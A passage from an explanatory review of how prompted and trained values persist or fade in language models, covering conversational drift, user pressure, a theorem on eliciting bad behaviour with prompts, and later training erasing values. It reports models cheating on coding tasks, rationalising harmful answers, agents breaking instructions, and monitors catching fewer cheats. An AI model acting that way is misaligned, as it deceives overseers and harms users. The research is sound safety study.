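A separate model compared the student's latest questionnaire ratings with the first ones and wrote a correction, which reduced drift by 87%. The researchers measured drift with the same questionnaire, so the correction targeted the items that determined the result, and 87% may overstate the effect. None of the methods stopped drift completely.

Leins and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a model can describe its assigned character consistently when asked, even as its spontaneous behaviour drifts. Asking a model late in a conversation whether it respects tradition is therefore a weak test of whether its advice still reflects that value. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift as a bounded, random process rather than an inevitable decline. If so, a prompt might lose only part of its effect.

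A trained value may fade less than a prompted one, because fine-tuning changes a model's predictions throughout an answer, not mainly at its start. But LIMA's early trouble with live conversations shows that training on single questions doesn't guarantee a lasting value either.

### A user who wants something else

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt and the user favour opposite values. In *Model vs. User*, they steered three assistant models toward one side of a conflict between self-direction and security, or between universalism and power. Another model played the user for ten turns and favoured either the same value or the opposite one. The researchers scored each value with a classifier trained on the assistant's activations, and tracked the difference

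$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b},$$

where $z_t^{a}$ and $z_t^{b}$ are the standardised scores for the two values on turn $t$. A positive number means that value $a$ is ahead.

Without any steering, all three models leaned toward self-direction and universalism. When the assistant's steering and the user promoted opposing values, the value the model already favoured was ahead on average in 39 of 48 cases. Whether the user or the steering promoted the favoured value made little difference. Half of the 48 cases used prompts and half used activation steering, and the exceptions were spread across both.

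Models didn't always keep a prompted value even when the user favoured it too. When both the prompt and the user favoured power, Llama-3.1-8B moved toward it for three or four turns but was favouring universalism again by turn seven. Reminders triggered by an LLM judge kept it favouring power throughout, but in the conflict between self-direction and security, reminders worked no better than a plain prompt.

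In one comparison, more than half of the apparent fading would probably have happened without the prompt. When Qwen3-14B was prompted for self-direction and the user favoured security, its score dropped by 1.96 between the first turn and the last. When only the user was steered, the score still dropped by 1.18. The classifier that produced these scores is only moderately accurate, and nobody checked them against human judgements of the conversations.

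Tradition, like security, conflicts with self-direction. A prompt telling a model to value tradition would therefore probably have less effect if a user kept insisting that going to a concert instead of a memorial dinner was a personal choice.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave agents 12 programming tasks and a system prompt that put one value above another, while the working files contained material supporting the opposite priority. When the prompt favoured efficiency and the files favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke no instructions at first but broke them in every run by the ninth task. It rarely gave up security for efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1 had a different weakness, sometimes giving up privacy for usefulness.

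In both studies, the prompt conflicted with values from the developers' full training. The results suggest that such values outlast the prompt, but a value trained on 1,500 examples may be much weaker.

### A theoretical limit on both methods

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if a model can still produce a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text and a well-behaved one:

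$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

For tradition, $P_-$ might be text by people who dismiss custom, and $\alpha$ is the weight of that source before the model has read any prompt. After a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model is continuing the bad source:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that fits the bad source better raises these odds. If each sentence multiplies the ratio by $e^\beta$ on average, the odds are roughly even after $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of length

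$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the level that defines the bad source, on a scale from −1 to 1.

If $\alpha$ is about two in a billion and $\beta$ is 10, both within the ranges estimated for Llama models, the odds are even after two sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence, because the number of sentences needed depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than half a sentence.

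An aligning prompt increases the length of text that the proof shows is sufficient to misalign the model, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. At the ratio of 1.5 estimated in one case, ten sentences of instructions add about 15 sentences, plus some smaller terms. A much shorter text may also work. In a test on Llama 2, an aligning prompt delayed misalignment by only about one sentence.

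In a conversation, each good reply from the model stays in the context and makes the good source more likely, so the required length grows with the amount the model has written. This may be one reason a user's first few attempts fail.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The bad source has a weight above zero, however small.
- It stays bad whatever the prompt.
- The two sources remain distinguishable as the text gets longer, by at least $\beta$ per sentence on average.

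A real model doesn't have two separable sources, so Wolf and colleagues measured stand-ins. Their results roughly followed the predicted curve. They also found signs that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would lower $\alpha$ and raise $\beta$. These changes have opposite effects on the prompt length required, so the question remains open.

The theorem covers both prompted and fine-tuned models. SFT makes unwanted answers less probable but not impossible, so it can't guarantee protection under the theorem's assumptions. PICACO's success against one known attack doesn't guarantee it either. The theorem shows only that some prompt can elicit unwanted answers. It doesn't predict how often ordinary users will write such a prompt. That frequency matters more to a family-advice service than to a system that attackers target.

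### Removing or cancelling the prompt

A prompted value lasts only as long as the prompt is present, while a trained one stays in the weights. A user may also try to override a prompt that is still present. Maiya and colleagues tested this with their 11 characters by taking 500 ordinary questions and adding instructions to stop playing the character. They then used a classifier to predict the intended character from each answer.

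Models given a character in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their character best on average, and those that went through both training stages did better than those with preference tuning alone. Activation steering also preserved the character much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma, but did poorly on Qwen.

The test is somewhat biased toward training. A prompted model that is asked to stop playing a role has two conflicting instructions, and following the later one is reasonable. For a trained model, the character has become the default, so there may be no other role to return to. The test is still the closest thing to a direct comparison of how long prompted and trained behaviour lasts. But the training included preference tuning and used far more data, so the test can't show how long the effects of SFT on a few hundred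 examples would last.

### More training

Later training can undo a trained value. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues found that models tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pre-training, and that the more deeply they had been aligned, the faster they returned to that behaviour when trained in the opposite direction. They call this elasticity, and explain it by treating a model as a compressed version of its training data. Pre-training supplies far more of that data than alignment does, so it affects the weights much more.

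*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises experiments in which models trained on more well-behaved examples did better at first but got worse faster when trained on bad ones. Larger models also had a steeper initial decline. Some of this may be because a model that starts with a higher score has further to fall.

If pre-training has the most lasting effect on a model, values might last longer when the model learns them from documents, as in model spec midtraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. An LLM judge scored the models'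 answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to 6 and then disappeared, even though the later training contained nothing against compassion. This is a serious warning for developers who plan to add a value before training the model for another task.

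However, the model trained on questions and answers improved during the later training, so the table doesn't show that fine-tuned values fade faster. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the improvement is related to differences in format between the two sets of questions and answers. The test evidently measures something besides compassion, because ordinary instruction training also raised a base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%. The documents also provided 27 times as many relevant tokens, so their initial lead may be due to quantity as much as format.

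Some effects lasted longer. Training on the animal documents also made the models more compassionate toward people, and the difference from a control model was still significant after further instruction training. In another experiment, SFT greatly reduced compassion toward animals but reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it writes itself, while SFT trains it to imitate answers from another source.

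Earlier research by Tice and colleagues found that the effects of such documents survived later SFT. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the results differ because of the order of training, since they added documents to a model that could already follow instructions. But their experiment with the two kinds of later training started from a base model, and SFT reduced compassion there too. The amount of data could also matter.

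Other recent work is just as divided, according to the review by Khursheed and colleagues. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning for other abilities, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of documents about a constitution persisted through training for harmlessness. But in other work, some effects of midtraining disappeared during ordinary post-training, and a small share of conflicting examples was enough to erase them.

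### Rewarding the opposite behaviour

Khursheed and colleagues studied a harsher case, in which later training rewards what the model's constitution forbids. They used reinforcement learning to reward their constitution-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b for either giving harmful answers to requests disguised in a particular way or cheating on coding tasks.

The original model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models reached 60% by then, and by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. When the researchers continued to reward following the constitution on other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. A model trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the slowdown.

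The constitution affected the models' reasoning more than their decisions. The constitution-trained models prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because the request concerned "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of cases. Such excuses could alert a monitor that reads the reasoning. But after training that rewarded cheating, monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats on one of two coding tests.

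More of the constitution training's effect survived in behaviour that the later training didn't reward. After learning to cheat at coding, the constitution-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original model on short written tasks. After training on harmful requests, lying increased in the original model but hardly at all in the constitution-trained ones. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the later training didn't reward breaking any rule. These results come from one fairly small model, with a single run of constitution training for each version.

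Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not bring refusals close to their earlier level, so operators can't rely on a good prompt to repair a value that later training has damaged. Later training can also weaken purely prompted values, because following a prompt is a trained ability. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary SFT on maths solutions badly damaged that ability. An operator who fine-tunes a model for one task should therefore test again whether it follows the value instructions in its prompt.
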